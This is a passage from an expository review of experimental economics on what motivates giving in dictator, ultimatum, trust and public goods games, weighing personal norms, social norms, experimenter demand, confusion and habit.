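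This shows that people care about something besides money, most obviously a belief that lying is wrong. The evidence linking that belief to giving is weaker. Biziou-van Pol and colleagues (2015) found that people who told the truth in this game also gave more in the dictator game and cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma. Capraro and Perc infer that personal norms drive all three behaviors, but they acknowledge that nobody had directly tested this in the sender-receiver game. Truthful people might be generous for some other reason.

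### Does it help to ask people what is right?

If people want to do what is right but don't always think about it, a reminder should make them more generous. Capraro, Jagfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing altruistic and cooperative behaviour with simple moral nudges*, gave 20 cents each to Americans in the role of dictator. Just before deciding, some had to say what they personally thought was morally right to do, and others what their society considered right. The rest got no question.

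The two questions worked about equally well. On average, they raised gifts from 21.2% to 30.6% of the money, and cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma from 33% to 48%. The effect carried over to a second game that had no reminder, where dictators who had answered the question about their own view gave 25.5%, compared with 18% for those who had never been asked it. In a crowdfunding campaign with 1,800 people, such reminders increased donations to humanitarian organisations by about 44%.

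These results show that moral reminders can work, but not that they work through personal norms. If people cared only about their own standards, a question about society's standards should have had less effect than one about their own. Capraro and Perc suggest that thinking about one kind of norm may bring the other to mind, which is plausible but makes the two hard to tell apart. In its report on the study, the British Psychological Society also asked whether people sincerely wanted to do right or just felt that giving was appropriate in the experiment.

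Reminders about personal or social norms don't always make people more honest. *Human behaviour through a LENS* (2024) lists studies in which they had no effect on honesty, and one in which a reminder about personal norms made people claim more than they had earned.

### Turning down money to no effect

Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara (2025), in *Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games*, used moral reminders in the impunity game, where the proposer has no strategic reason to give. He offers a split, and the responder states the smallest offer she will accept. If the offer is below her minimum, she gets nothing, but he still keeps his share and never learns that she rejected it. This makes his offer much like a gift in the dictator game.

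In their second experiment, 1,030 Americans divided 10 pence in either this game or the ultimatum game. The experimenters told half of them to decide "according to what you think is morally right":

| Average, out of 10 pence | No reminder | Reminder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ultimatum game: offer | 4.79 | 4.95 |
| Ultimatum game: smallest acceptable offer | 4.04 | 3.97 |
| Impunity game: offer | 4.32 | 4.92 |
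| Impunity game: smallest acceptable offer | 3.39 | 4.23 |

Only the two changes in the impunity game were statistically significant. Proposers in the ultimatum game already had a selfish reason to offer half, and 81% of them did so without a reminder, so there was little room for a moral reminder to increase that share.

The responders in the impunity game are the most surprising. Someone who rejects 3 pence out of 10 leaves the proposer with 7 and herself with nothing. She is poorer, the gap between them is wider, and she hasn't punished anyone. None of the payoff formulas, including inequality aversion, can explain this. A personal norm against accepting unfair treatment could, and it would also explain why a moral reminder raised responders' demands. But with only pennies at stake, some people may have demanded half because it sounded like the moral answer.

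Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara's first experiment, with 1,542 people, compared choices in the two games with answers to a questionnaire about general moral views. People with stronger moral views offered more in the impunity game but not in the ultimatum game. Responders who put more weight on care and fairness accepted lower offers in the impunity game, whereas those who put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity demanded more. People who follow their morals can therefore make opposite choices. The researchers say they didn't try to separate personal norms from social norms.

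### Do the labels just tell people what the experimenter wants?

An experimenter who describes an option as "nice", or tells people to do what is right, strongly hints at which choice they expect. Capraro and Rand accept this and reply that "the demand effect is our manipulation", because they wanted to study how people respond to being told what is appropriate.

That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it doesn't establish why participants followed the hint. A participant may follow it because it shows her what is right or because she wants to please the person who gave it. The correlation with the dictator game, which had no moral label, is some evidence that whatever made people follow the label is also connected with ordinary giving. But a dictator may also guess that the experimenter wants her to share, so a general wish to please could explain both her giving and her following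 the label.

Concern for reputation is a less likely explanation. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara report that a 2021 study by Capraro, Jordan and Tappin, *Does observability amplify sensitivity to moral frames?*, found that the labels had similar effects whether people chose in public or in private.

### Their own standards or society's?

The best test of personal against social norms is by Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*. They put both into one formula:

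U = β·x + γ·S + δ·P

Here S is how appropriate the chooser thinks society finds an action, P is how appropriate she finds it herself, and β, γ and δ are the weights on money and the two norms. They estimated the weights in two steps:

1. In an online survey, 250 people rated every possible action in four games, once according to society's opinion and once according to their own. They earned 30 cents whenever their rating of society's opinion matched the most common answer, but nothing for their own opinions.
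2. About four weeks later, the same people played the four games in a laboratory in Cologne. They hadn't known that they would.

The games were an ordinary dictator game, a dictator game with a 40% tax on gifts, the ultimatum game, and a game in which an onlooker could pay to punish a stingy dictator.

The two sets of ratings were similar overall, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.76, but people gave different answers for about half of the actions. In the dictator game, they tended to find keeping money more acceptable than they thought society did. When the recipient was a charity, they tended to be stricter than they thought society was.

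Dividing each norm's weight by the weight on money shows what a one-point higher rating was worth, on a scale from −1 to 1. These are the values for the 127 people who played in private:

| Game | Own view | Society's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dictator | €1.92 | €1.01 |
| Dictator with tax | €2.26 | €1.86 |
| Ultimatum (responder) | €1.59 | €1.09 (not significant) |
| Punishment by an onlooker | €0.72 | €0.63 |

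People's own views were worth more in all four games, though only slightly more in the last. In the dictator game, the two values add up to €2.93, close to the $2.83 that Krupka and Weber's estimates imply for approval alone. The samples and questions differ, so this may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if Krupka and Weber's ratings had partly measured what people themselves thought was right.

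The other 123 people knew they would have to stand up afterwards, say their first names and read out their choices. Across the four games, having an audience roughly tripled the weight on society's view and left the weight on people's own views about the same. So social norms mattered more with an audience, as Capraro and Perc would expect. But they also mattered in private, which makes it hard to argue that anonymous giving depends on personal norms alone.

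Bašić and Verrina also compared how well different versions of the formula predicted choices. In private, the version with only personal norms predicted choices better than the version with only social norms, in each game and in all the games combined. In public, the version with only social norms usually predicted better than the one with only personal norms. Including both norms usually gave the best predictions.

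### Do stated beliefs explain choices or excuse them?

Someone who intends to keep the money may say that keeping it is fine. Bašić and Verrina reduced this problem by asking about norms four weeks before anyone played, and their results held up when they excluded people who remembered their earlier answers well. The results also held up in another experiment where the experimenters couldn't link choices to people, so participants weren't just trying to look principled.

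People may also rate an action as appropriate because they would like to take it. Bašić and Verrina reply that people often chose actions they had rated low, and that money and society's view still helped to predict choices. This shows that the ratings aren't just a list of the actions people prefer. But Bašić and Verrina measured personal norms without changing them, so, as with Krupka and Weber's ratings, something else could cause both the ratings and the choices.

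### Are personal norms the better explanation?

The evidence is too weak to support Capraro and Perc's claim that personal norms explain unselfish behaviour better than social preferences do. The relabelling experiments show that payoffs aren't all that matters, but people could care about both payoffs and doing right. To find out which matters more, researchers would have to put both into one formula, as economists have done with a Kantian kind of morality. Bašić and Verrina didn't do this, because none of the formulas they compared included the other player's payoff.

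*Human behaviour through a LENS* concludes that the influence of personal norms relative to social norms, both injunctive and descriptive, also "remains unclear". Capraro and Perc themselves accept that payoffs and social norms play some part. They cite a working paper in which some people followed their personal norms and others followed injunctive norms when the two conflicted.

In at least one game, the stag hunt, people seem to cooperate mainly because of the payoffs. Two players do best if both cooperate, but one who cooperates alone does worse than if she had played safe. Capraro, Rodriguez-Lara and Ruiz-Martos (2020) found that cooperation came mainly from a preference for efficiency and not from moral preferences. This isn't a direct counterexample, because the hypothesis is mainly about behaviour that can't raise a player's own payoff, and cooperating in the stag hunt can.

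Another difficulty is that people who give more as dictators aren't especially likely to reject low offers, according to Peysakhovich and colleagues (2014). If a single wish to do right drove both, we might expect the same people to do both. Capraro and Perc suggest that the two behaviours come from different personal norms. That may be true, but a theory that can add a new norm for each behaviour is hard to refute.

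### What makes an action seem right?

In Capraro and Rand's survey, 89% of people said that giving half was the right thing to do in the dictator game. They presumably think so because half is fair or because the stranger would benefit, so personal norms, like social norms, may overlap with social preferences. Believing that giving half is right isn't enough to make people do it, since dictators in Capraro and Rand's main study gave only about 29% on average.

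The formula includes no way to calculate P, so, like Krupka and Weber's, it needs new ratings for every game. In 2020, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov tried to avoid this by using the payoffs to calculate how appropriate an action is. In their theory, an action is less appropriate the more dissatisfied it leaves the players, compared with what they could have got. Capraro and Perc object that if this were right, nobody would refuse an outcome that is better for everyone, yet some people tell the truth when a lie would benefit both players.

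Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2024), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, propose that the utility function should include the words that describe an option as well as its consequences. Capraro and Perc had earlier suggested estimating P with sentiment analysis, in which a computer scores how positive or negative a text is. Researchers could then make a prediction before anyone plays or rates the game. The prediction would be a demanding test, because in Capraro and Vanzo's experiment "steal" changed behaviour a great deal, while "take" and "give" produced no clear difference.

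## Is some of the giving a mistake, a habit or an attempt to please the experimenter?

An experimenter who labels one option "nice" hints at the choice she hopes for. The plain dictator game may hint at one too. Bardsley argued in 2008 that giving in this game may be an artefact of the experiment. A participant who gets $10 and reads that she may pass some of it to a stranger will probably wonder what the study is about. Giving is the only thing the game lets her do, so she may conclude that she is supposed to give.

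Bardsley's evidence was that letting dictators take money could reverse their generosity. But people may also give less when they can take money because the norm is different, and Bardsley himself thought economists should take such norms seriously. A direct test of experimenter demand has to change what participants think the experimenter wants without changing their options.

### Telling dictators what would please the experimenter

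de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, did this with about 1,500 Americans who each divided $1 online. In one experiment, some dictators read that the researchers expected people to give more than they normally would, and others read that they expected people to give less. A second experiment used a stronger message: "You will do us a favor if you give more" (or less) than normal. These are the average gifts:

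| Type of message | Message favours giving more | No message | Message favours giving less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expectation | 38.2% | 31.3% | 31.8% |
| Request for a favour | 43.4% | 28.2% | 25.1% |

So dictators still gave a quarter of the money when they knew that giving less would please the experimenter.

To show what follows from this, de Quidt and colleagues use a formula that can be written as:

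U = v(a) + φ·a·E(h)

Here a is the gift, v(a) is how much the dictator would value the result if she didn't care about the experimenter, and φ (phi) is how much she wants to please the experimenter. The number h is 1 if the experimenter wants large gifts and −1 if the experimenter wants small ones, and E(h) is the dictator's estimate of h. She gives more than she otherwise would if E(h) is above zero, and less if it is below zero. The gift she would make for her own reasons therefore lies between the amounts in the two outer columns, as long as each message is strong enough to outweigh any hint in the game about what the experimenter wants.

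Suppose the game alone makes her 80% sure that the experimenter wants large gifts, so E(h) is 0.6. She then reads a message suggesting that the experimenter wants small ones. If the message alone would have made her 90% sure of that, E(h) falls to −0.38, and she gives less than she would for her own reasons. If it would have made her only 75% sure, E(h) falls to 0.14, so she is still giving partly to please the experimenter, and the lower limit is wrong.

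The rules of the dictator game are unlikely to be a clearer signal of what the experimenter wants than an explicit statement of it. But asking people to give less "than you normally would" implies that they normally give something, so the request may not fully cancel the hint that Bardsley had in mind.

The request to give more raised gifts by 15 percentage points, while the request to give less lowered them by only 3. If people in the plain game were already giving to please the experimenter, we would expect the opposite, because they would learn nothing new from a request for more. Part of the difference may arise because many dictators already give nothing and can't give less.

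People do sometimes try to please the experimenter. In a further experiment, 999 people played either the dictator game or an investment game twice, and the second time they were asked, as a favour, to change their choice in a particular direction. About 65% changed it as requested, 30% didn't change it, and 5% changed it in the opposite direction. Most people will apparently go along with an experimenter's explicit request, but the ordinary game seems to give only weak hints about what the experimenter wants.

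De Quidt and colleagues used the same method to set limits for other unselfish behaviour. Responders in the ultimatum game who were asked to accept less still demanded an average of about 34 cents out of $1. Second players in the trust game who were asked to return less still returned an average of 29 cents.

### Can demand change the conclusions?

Most experiments compare two versions of a game, so hints about what the experimenter wants matter most if they differ between the versions. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) asked whether an ill-intentioned researcher could use such hints to produce a false result. They had 236 students in Pittsburgh decide how much of $20 to donate to a food bank, once with the experimenters matching the donation and once without. The food bank received an average of $17.54 per student with matching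 and $8.92 without.

The researchers then tried to eliminate the difference between matched and unmatched donations. They asked students whose donations were matched to choose lower amounts, and students whose donations were unmatched to choose higher ones. The food bank still received $6.20 more with matching. Such requests also failed to remove two well-known effects in choices about lotteries, and the results were similar among about 1,500 people online. Opposing requests could create a false difference only in the online samples, and only when the true difference was close to zero.

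Matching roughly doubles what the charity gets, so its effect would be hard to hide. Some differences between versions of the dictator game are much smaller. Recipients in the pooled studies got about 8 percentage points more when dictators took money than when they gave it, while gifts differed by 18 points between de Quidt and colleagues' two most extreme requests. Different hints could therefore explain the 8-point difference. They are less likely to fully explain List's result, in which the option to take $5 changed the average transfer by $3.81, or about a quarter of the $15 that the two players had between them.

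More recent studies also find small effects. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) told some of their 2,254 participants what the researchers expected to find. This changed participants' beliefs about the hypothesis but had no detectable effect on what they did in a dictator game or in two other tasks. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 results from 52 psychology studies that gave people such cues. On average, the cues moved responses by 0.21 standard deviations in the expected direction, although the effect varied a lot between studies.

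De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude in their review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, that the potential impact of these effects is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them. They are partly reviewing their own work, but Woodley and colleagues' results agree with their conclusions.

### Do people give less once they are used to experiments?

If dictators give because giving seems like the thing to do in an unfamiliar game, they should give less as they gain experience. There is some evidence for this. In *You'll Never Walk Alone*, Tjøtta (2016) had Norwegian students either keep 450 kroner and leave 50 for another student or split the money equally. Among students who had never been in an experiment, 79% split the money equally, compared with 56% of those who had been in one and 38% of those who had been in two or more. However, students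 who keep coming back to experiments may simply be more interested in money.

Brosig-Koch, Riechmann and Weimann (2017) ran dictator games with the same people three times, several weeks apart. Selfish choices became more common, which they attributed partly to a weaker demand effect. De Jong found the same increase in a partial replication for a master's thesis. The decline in giving shows that people's first gifts are larger than what they will go on giving, but it doesn't show why. Besides a weaker demand effect, people might give less the third time because they feel they have already done their share, or because a habit from daily life wears off.

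### People who don't know they are in an experiment

Another way to remove experimenter demand is to hide the experiment. In *Natural-field dictator game shows no altruistic giving* (Winking and Mizer, 2013), a man at Las Vegas bus stops told people he was in a hurry to leave town and gave them some casino chips while another stranger stood nearby. Nobody shared the chips, whether or not the man suggested that they could share them with the stranger. When people at the same sites knew they were in an experiment, they gave in much the same way as dictators usually do.

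This result is hard to explain if people simply like strangers to have more money. But the two situations differ in more than people's awareness of the experiment. Someone at a bus stop who wants to share has to walk up to a stranger and explain herself, whereas a dictator in the laboratory only has to write down a number. The chips also look like a personal gift, while the experimenter in the laboratory presents the money as something to divide.

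People who don't know that anyone is studying them do give up money in other situations. In *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at places such as hotels, banks and post offices in 40 countries. Staff contacted the owner about 40% of the time if the wallet held no money and 51% if it held about $13. Since the money in a wallet belongs to somebody, returning it is closer to not stealing than to giving. Together, the two studies suggest that people outside the laboratory are far more likely to respect a stranger's property than to share a windfall.

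Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019), in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, compared how the same people behaved in the games and outside them. Participants played games such as the dictator game and the trust game. As they left, people asked them for help, such as carrying boxes or donating to charity. Behaviour in the games was a poor guide both to who helped and to the good deeds that participants reported from their past.

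We shouldn't expect behaviour in one game to closely match one favour. Whether someone helps carry a box depends on whether she has a bad back or is in a hurry, as well as on her kindness, so even a perfect measure of kindness would predict it badly. Epper, Fehr and co-authors, using measures based on many choices, found that distributional preferences were related to charitable giving. Still, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's result is a good reason not to treat a single gift as a measure of a person's general generosity.

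### Why mistakes matter more in some games

A player in the dictator game needs to understand only that she keeps whatever she doesn't give away. In the public goods game, the most profitable choice is much less obvious. A player who sees the pot double may think her contribution was a good investment and overlook that most of the money goes to the others. She may also wrongly think that contributing pays as long as the others contribute.

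In both games, giving nothing is the most profitable choice, so every mistake by a selfish player looks like generosity. But misunderstanding is more likely in the public goods game, and experimenters estimate its effect by replacing the other players with computers, which can't benefit from what a player gives.

Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, told players that the other members of their group were computers whose contributions were already fixed. These players contributed about half as much as those who played with other people. Houser and Kurzban concluded that confusion accounts for about half of the contributions in the ordinary game, and kindness for the rest.

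Researchers often ask players how much they would contribute for each amount that the others might contribute, then sort the players into types by their answers. They call those who match the others "conditional cooperators" and usually suppose that these players care about fairness. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) found that people fell into the same types when they played with computers. Those who misunderstood how to earn the most also contributed more, and the usual practice questions didn't guarantee that people understood.

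Wang and colleagues (2024) replied in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*. They gave participants more training and added a question about which choice would earn the most. Participants then contributed significantly more when playing with people than with computers, and the mix of types also differed. This suggests that the earlier similarity came at least partly from poor understanding, and that people who understand the game still contribute for the sake of others.

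Wang and colleagues also suggest that many of the contributions to computers followed a social norm. If so, Houser and Kurzban's method counts some norm-following as confusion, because it subtracts everything people contribute when nobody can benefit, whatever their reason.

### Giving up money when there is no recipient

Tjøtta found something similar in a dictator game with no recipient. He asked 91 students to choose between 450 kroner and 250, and 29% chose 250. Across seven such experiments with 3,351 people, about a third chose the smaller amount.

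In the next experiment, he randomly assigned students to choose either with or without a recipient:

| Choice | Students | Gave up 200 kroner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 450 for oneself and 50 for another student, or 250 each | 76 | 76% |
| 450 for oneself, or 250 | 75 | 36% |

A recipient therefore makes a large difference, but even without one, nearly half as many people gave up the money. People who took less when alone also tended to give more as dictators. Tjøtta points out that we wouldn't expect this if dictators cared only about how the money was split between themselves and the recipient.

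Some of these people may have misread the question. To find out, Tjøtta put a similar choice, between 1,000 and 1,800 kroner, to about 1,000 Norwegians in a national survey and then asked them for their reasons. Of the 23% who chose the smaller prize, 214 explained themselves:

- 42% mentioned a norm, for example that they weren't greedy or hadn't taken part for the money.
- 26% thought that the rest of the money could go to somebody else, such as a charity.
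- 12% had misunderstood the question. One thought that the smaller prize would be easier to win.

Only six people said the researchers would benefit. The reasons people gave may be partly rationalisations, and the prize was only a small chance of winning money, so they gave up little by taking less. Even so, misunderstandings accounted for less than 3% of respondents. The better explanation seems to be that many people think it is wrong to take as much as they can get. Some also imagine a recipient when the experimenter doesn't provide one, so their choices may express a social preference after all.

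### How much giving could carelessness explain?

People also make careless choices even when they understand the rules. Suppose everyone is selfish, but some dictators pick an amount at random, anywhere from nothing to all of the money, and so give half on average. To produce the 28% average in Engel's meta-analysis, about 57% of dictators would have to choose at random. Half of those would give more than half the money, but hardly anyone does so in the plain game. Carelessness also can't explain why so many people give exactly half, or why the choices of Andreoni and Miller's participants rarely contradicted each other.

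Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara (2015), in *Social preferences and cognitive reflection*, provide a more direct check. In some of the 24 decisions, a dictator could raise her own payoff without changing the recipient's. She had no reason to take less than the maximum, except carelessness or a feeling like the one Tjøtta's participants described. On average, dictators who did well on a short reasoning test took 99.4% of the maximum, and those who did badly took 97.7%. These dictators moved a slider and saw both payoffs on the screen, so they could easily see that taking more hurt nobody.

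Carelessness can still affect the details of people's choices. In *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences*, Witzig (2024) had people choose repeatedly between money for themselves and money for someone else. Some of them had to do arithmetic to work out the amounts. They reacted less to changes in the amounts and favoured the other person more often. The arithmetic had a similar effect when people only had to compare numbers and nobody else's money was involved.

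One explanation is that difficulty pushes choices towards fifty-fifty. Someone who takes the selfish option 70% of the time when the amounts are clear might take it only 60% of the time when they are unclear, without being any kinder. This matters most for experiments that infer preferences from long lists of choices. The plain game has one decision and simple numbers, so there is less to confuse people.

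### Is generosity a habit from daily life?

People who help others in daily life are often helped in return, so they may learn to help without working out each time whether they will benefit. David Rand and colleagues call this idea the social heuristics hypothesis. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, in this case to cooperate. According to the hypothesis, people also follow this rule in the laboratory, where giving earns them nothing, unless they stop to think.

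Unlike theories of social preferences, the hypothesis that giving is a habit predicts that people will cooperate more in one-shot games when they have less time to think. When cooperating can earn them more money, thinking longer shouldn't make them more selfish, because it may lead them to the same choice as habit.

Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, used a one-shot public goods game to test whether people give more when they decide quickly. They told some players to decide within ten seconds and others to wait at least ten seconds. Those under time pressure contributed more. But many of them took longer than ten seconds, and the researchers left those players out of the main comparison.

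In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated this experiment together, led by Bouwmeester and colleagues. They analysed the results both ways:

| Extra contribution under time pressure | Original study | 21 laboratories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only players who kept to the time limits | 15.3 points | 10.4 points |
| All players | 8.6 points | −0.4 points |

In the replication, about 66% of the players under time pressure missed the deadline, while only 7.5% of those who had to wait answered too soon. Excluding everyone who broke the limits therefore leaves unusually fast people in one group and nearly everybody in the other. If people inclined to cooperate decide faster, time pressure will appear to increase cooperation even if it has no effect. Comparing all players preserves the random assignment and shows no effect.

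Time pressure could also make people misunderstand the game. In a public goods game, this confusion would look like cooperation, so even a reliable effect of time pressure wouldn't prove that people have a cooperative habit.

### Does thinking less make people more generous?

Besides putting people under time pressure, experimenters have tried to make them rely on intuition by giving them a number to remember while they decide, tiring them out beforehand, or telling them to trust their feelings. In a 2016 meta-analysis of 67 studies, Rand found that such methods increased cooperation when cooperating couldn't earn people more money and made no difference when it could, as the hypothesis predicts.

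A larger meta-analysis by Kvarven and colleagues (2020), *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited*, covered 82 experiments with about 29,000 people. It found a smaller average effect, and no clear effect without six experiments that told people to rely on emotion over reason. That instruction may itself suggest being kind, so those experiments are a poor test of what people do by habit.

The evidence from dictator games is no better for the hypothesis. Rand and colleagues reported in 2016 that relying on intuition made women, but not men, give more, perhaps because others expect women to be generous and giving becomes a habit for them. But *Altruism, fast and slow?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens, 2020) pooled 22 studies with more than 12,000 people and found that the average effect of intuition was very close to zero. It also found little sign that intuition mattered for particular groups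 of people or in particular kinds of experiment.

The evidence is more mixed when researchers compare people who differ in how much they reflect. Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara used a test with questions such as this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? The intuitive answer is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. They classed people as impulsive if they gave at least two intuitive wrong answers, and as reflective if they gave at least two right answers.

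| Share of the recipient's possible gain that dictators chose to give | Impulsive | Reflective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Giving cost the dictator money | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| Giving was free | 64.0% | 74.2% |

If generosity were a habit that reflection overcomes, we would expect the first row but not the second, because a habit of helping should matter at least as much when help is free. Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara conclude that impulsive people are more averse to inequality, whereas reflective people keep more money but are happy to help when it costs them nothing. With only 96 dictators and no random assignment, the study can't show that reflection causes either difference.

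None of this rules out habit altogether, because time-pressure experiments can detect only habits that a few seconds' thought can overcome. A person who has shared all her life may go on sharing however long she thinks about it, but then her habit is hard to distinguish from a preference or a personal norm.

### Could evolution have made people generous to strangers?

Evolution might have favoured generosity towards strangers because our ancestors could rarely be sure that they would never meet someone again. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot encounters*, Delton, Krasnow, Cosmides and Tooby (2011) simulated a population whose members met in pairs, some once and others repeatedly, and could cooperate or not. Individuals had only imperfect clues about whether they would meet their partner again, and those who gained more from their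 encounters left more offspring. The population evolved to cooperate often, even in encounters that individuals judged to be one-shot.

This is because one of the two possible mistakes costs much more than the other. Suppose cooperating costs a person $1 and gives her partner $3. Suppose also that the partner cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever she did in the previous round.

- If they meet only once, cooperating costs her $1 compared with refusing.
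- If they meet ten times, cooperating throughout earns her $2 each time, or $20. If she always refuses, she gets $3 the first time and nothing afterwards. Refusing therefore costs her $17.

Cooperating is the better bet if the chance of meeting again is more than one in 18, or about 6%, so someone who is 90% sure she will never see the other person again should still cooperate.

Critics point out that this result depends on limiting what the simulated individuals can do. Zefferman (2014) showed that generosity in one-shot encounters doesn't reliably evolve when individuals can use a wider range of strategies. Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, found the same when individuals can change their behaviour after learning that a relationship will continue.

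Suppose that, in the example, she refuses the first time, learns that they will meet again, and cooperates from then on. She gets $3 in the first round and loses $1 in the second, when her partner copies her refusal. They then both cooperate for eight rounds, which earns her $16 and brings her total to $18, only $2 less than if she had cooperated from the start. With this strategy available, it pays to cooperate at first only if the chance of meeting again is above one in three. An experimenter who tells her that the game is one-shot should be able to convince her that the chance is lower than that.

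Zimmermann and Efferson also object to calling such generosity a bias. In their analysis, someone who calculates without bias should cooperate when the chance of meeting again is high enough.

Delton and colleagues' theory explains why people might have evolved to be generous, but not what they want when they give. So even if it is right, it is compatible with most explanations of why a dictator gives. Parents probably love their children because parents who did so left more descendants, but that doesn't mean they secretly care about descendants instead of their children. Similarly, evolution could have made people generous by making them care about strangers, enjoy giving, or feel bound by norms. Learning can also create such motives, since a child whose parents praise her for sharing may come to care about the people she shares with.

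The social heuristics hypothesis is a rival to social preferences because both are accounts of what happens at the moment of choice. Under this hypothesis, people give automatically and would often keep the money if they thought about it. An evolutionary theory would be a rival only if it included a similar account, such as that dictators give because some part of them still expects to meet the recipient again. In that case, they should stop giving once they are truly convinced that they never will.

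## Can one person's motives be told apart?

A gift of $4 out of $10 fits every motive described so far, and the dictator's own account of why she gave may be mistaken or flattering. The only way to identify her motive is to change the game and see whether her gift changes.

The table gives the predictions of each motive on its own. "Open" means the gift could rise, fall or stay the same, depending on details the theory leaves out. An asterisk marks a definite prediction unique to that motive.

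| Change to the game | Payoffs | Warm glow | Social image | Self-image | Social norm | Personal norm | Demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The experimenter doubles each gift | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| She can also take the recipient's money | Stay* | Fall | Fall | Fall | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| She can leave quietly with $9 | Stay | Stay | Fall | Fall | Fall | Fall | Fall |
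| The experimenter first gives the recipient $4 | Fall | Stay | Fall | Fall | Fall | Fall | Stay |
| The game is double-blind | Stay | Stay | Fall* | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| She learns the consequences only if she looks | Stay | Stay | Fall | Fall | Open | Open | Open |
| The instructions call keeping the money "stealing" | Stay* | Open | Rise | Rise | Rise | Rise | Rise |

These predictions apply only to a simple version of each motive. The payoffs column assumes convex preferences over the final amounts, so a theory with reference points, like Breitmoser and Vorjohann's, would change some entries. The warm-glow prediction for taking assumes that not taking the recipient's money feels like giving. The norm columns assume that people find keeping the money less bad when they could have taken more, and leaving the game less bad than staying and giving nothing.

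Only three cells have an asterisk. Adding a taking option or a new label can show that something besides payoffs matters, but not what it is. Changing the price of giving does not separate any of the motives by itself, because norms and concern for image could also make a person give more or less when the recipient gets more for each dollar she gives up.

### Three people who give $4

Ana, Beth and Carla each give $4 in the plain game, for different reasons:

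- Ana cares about both payoffs. Her utility is 0.6·ln x + 0.4·ln y, where x is her own money and y is the stranger's.
- Beth enjoys giving. Her utility is 0.6·ln x + 0.4·ln g, where g is her gift.
- Carla follows a rule. She thinks nobody who plays should leave the other person with less than $4, and breaking this rule would feel as bad as losing $5.

| Version | Ana | Beth | Carla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
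| Plain game | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| Double-blind | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| The experimenter doubles each gift | $4 | $4 | $2 |
| The experimenter first gives the recipient $4 | $1.60 | $4 | $0 |
| Offer to leave with $9 | Stays, gives $4 | Stays, gives $4 | Leaves |

If the experimenter gives the stranger $4, there is $14 in total. Ana wants the stranger to have 40% of it, or $5.60, so she gives $1.60. Beth doesn't care what the stranger already has, so her gift doesn't change. Carla gives nothing because the $4 already satisfies her rule. When offered the exit, Carla takes it because her rule applies only to people who play, and she prefers leaving with $9 to playing and keeping $6.

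The exit alone wouldn't distinguish Ana's motives from Beth's. Carla stands out here because she gives less when gifts are doubled, but someone who cared only about payoffs and strongly preferred equality would also give less.

Even after all these versions, we wouldn't know why Carla follows her rule. She may think that others approve of it, believe in it herself, or need to follow it to think well of herself. No single change in the first table separates any two of these motives. Bašić and Verrina could compare social and personal norms only by asking people about both in advance. Self-image and personal norms are even harder to separate, because people who break their own rules usually think less of themselves. Someone who wants to feel good about herself has less reason to look at hidden consequences than someone who wants to do right, but the latter may also believe that she has no duty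 to look.

A person may have several of these motives at once, so researchers need to observe the same person in several situations. Blanco et al. (2011) point out that tests of these theories mostly compare different groups of people in different games. A theory can then correctly predict the overall distribution of choices but be wrong about who makes which choice.

### Donors who copy some gifts and ignore others

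In *Dimensions of Donation Preferences*, Drouvelis and Marx (2019) had people in Britain earn money by solving arithmetic and word problems. Each participant then said how much she would donate to the same local charity in a series of scenarios, one of which counted. Some scenarios varied how much the other participants had given, and in others an anonymous donor added 45 pence per person.

Pure altruists should give less when the others or an anonymous donor give more, and pure warm-glow givers should not change what they give. About three quarters of the participants gave more when the others had given more, but the anonymous donor's money made no difference.

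People ignored the anonymous donor's gift, which on its own would have suggested pure warm glow, but they responded to other participants' gifts. They probably didn't take those gifts as a sign that the charity was good, because an anonymous gift should be a similar sign. Drouvelis and Marx conclude that people want to follow a norm of giving, aren't sure what it is, and learn about it from others like themselves. This seems the best explanation, although a wish not to feel meaner than the others would produce the same pattern.

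The participants also gave about 38 pence more for each extra £1 they received as a bonus, but only about 4 pence more for each extra £1 they earned, an amount that wasn't clearly different from zero. The people who responded most to bonuses weren't especially likely to respond to others' gifts, so generosity in this experiment varied in at least two separate ways.

### Two kinds of people who trust

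In the trust game, one action can have two motives. Espín, Exadaktylos and Neyse (2016), in *Heterogeneous Motives in the Trust Game*, visited 774 adults at home in Granada, Spain. The first player could keep €10 or pass it on. If the first player passed it on, the second player received €40 and could return €22 or keep everything. Everyone made decisions in both roles and also played the dictator and ultimatum games with €20.

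About 71% passed the money on, and a fifth of these people would have returned nothing as the recipient. Espín and colleagues used choices in the other games to find out how this fifth differed from the others who passed the money on. They classed people as strategic if those people offered more in the ultimatum game, where the other player could reject the offer, than they gave as dictators. They classed people as caring about efficiency if those people offered more as proposers than they demanded as responders, because a higher offer makes a costly rejection less likely.

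| First and second role in the trust game | Share of everyone | Strategic | Cared about efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed on the money and would return some | 57% | 24% | 51% |
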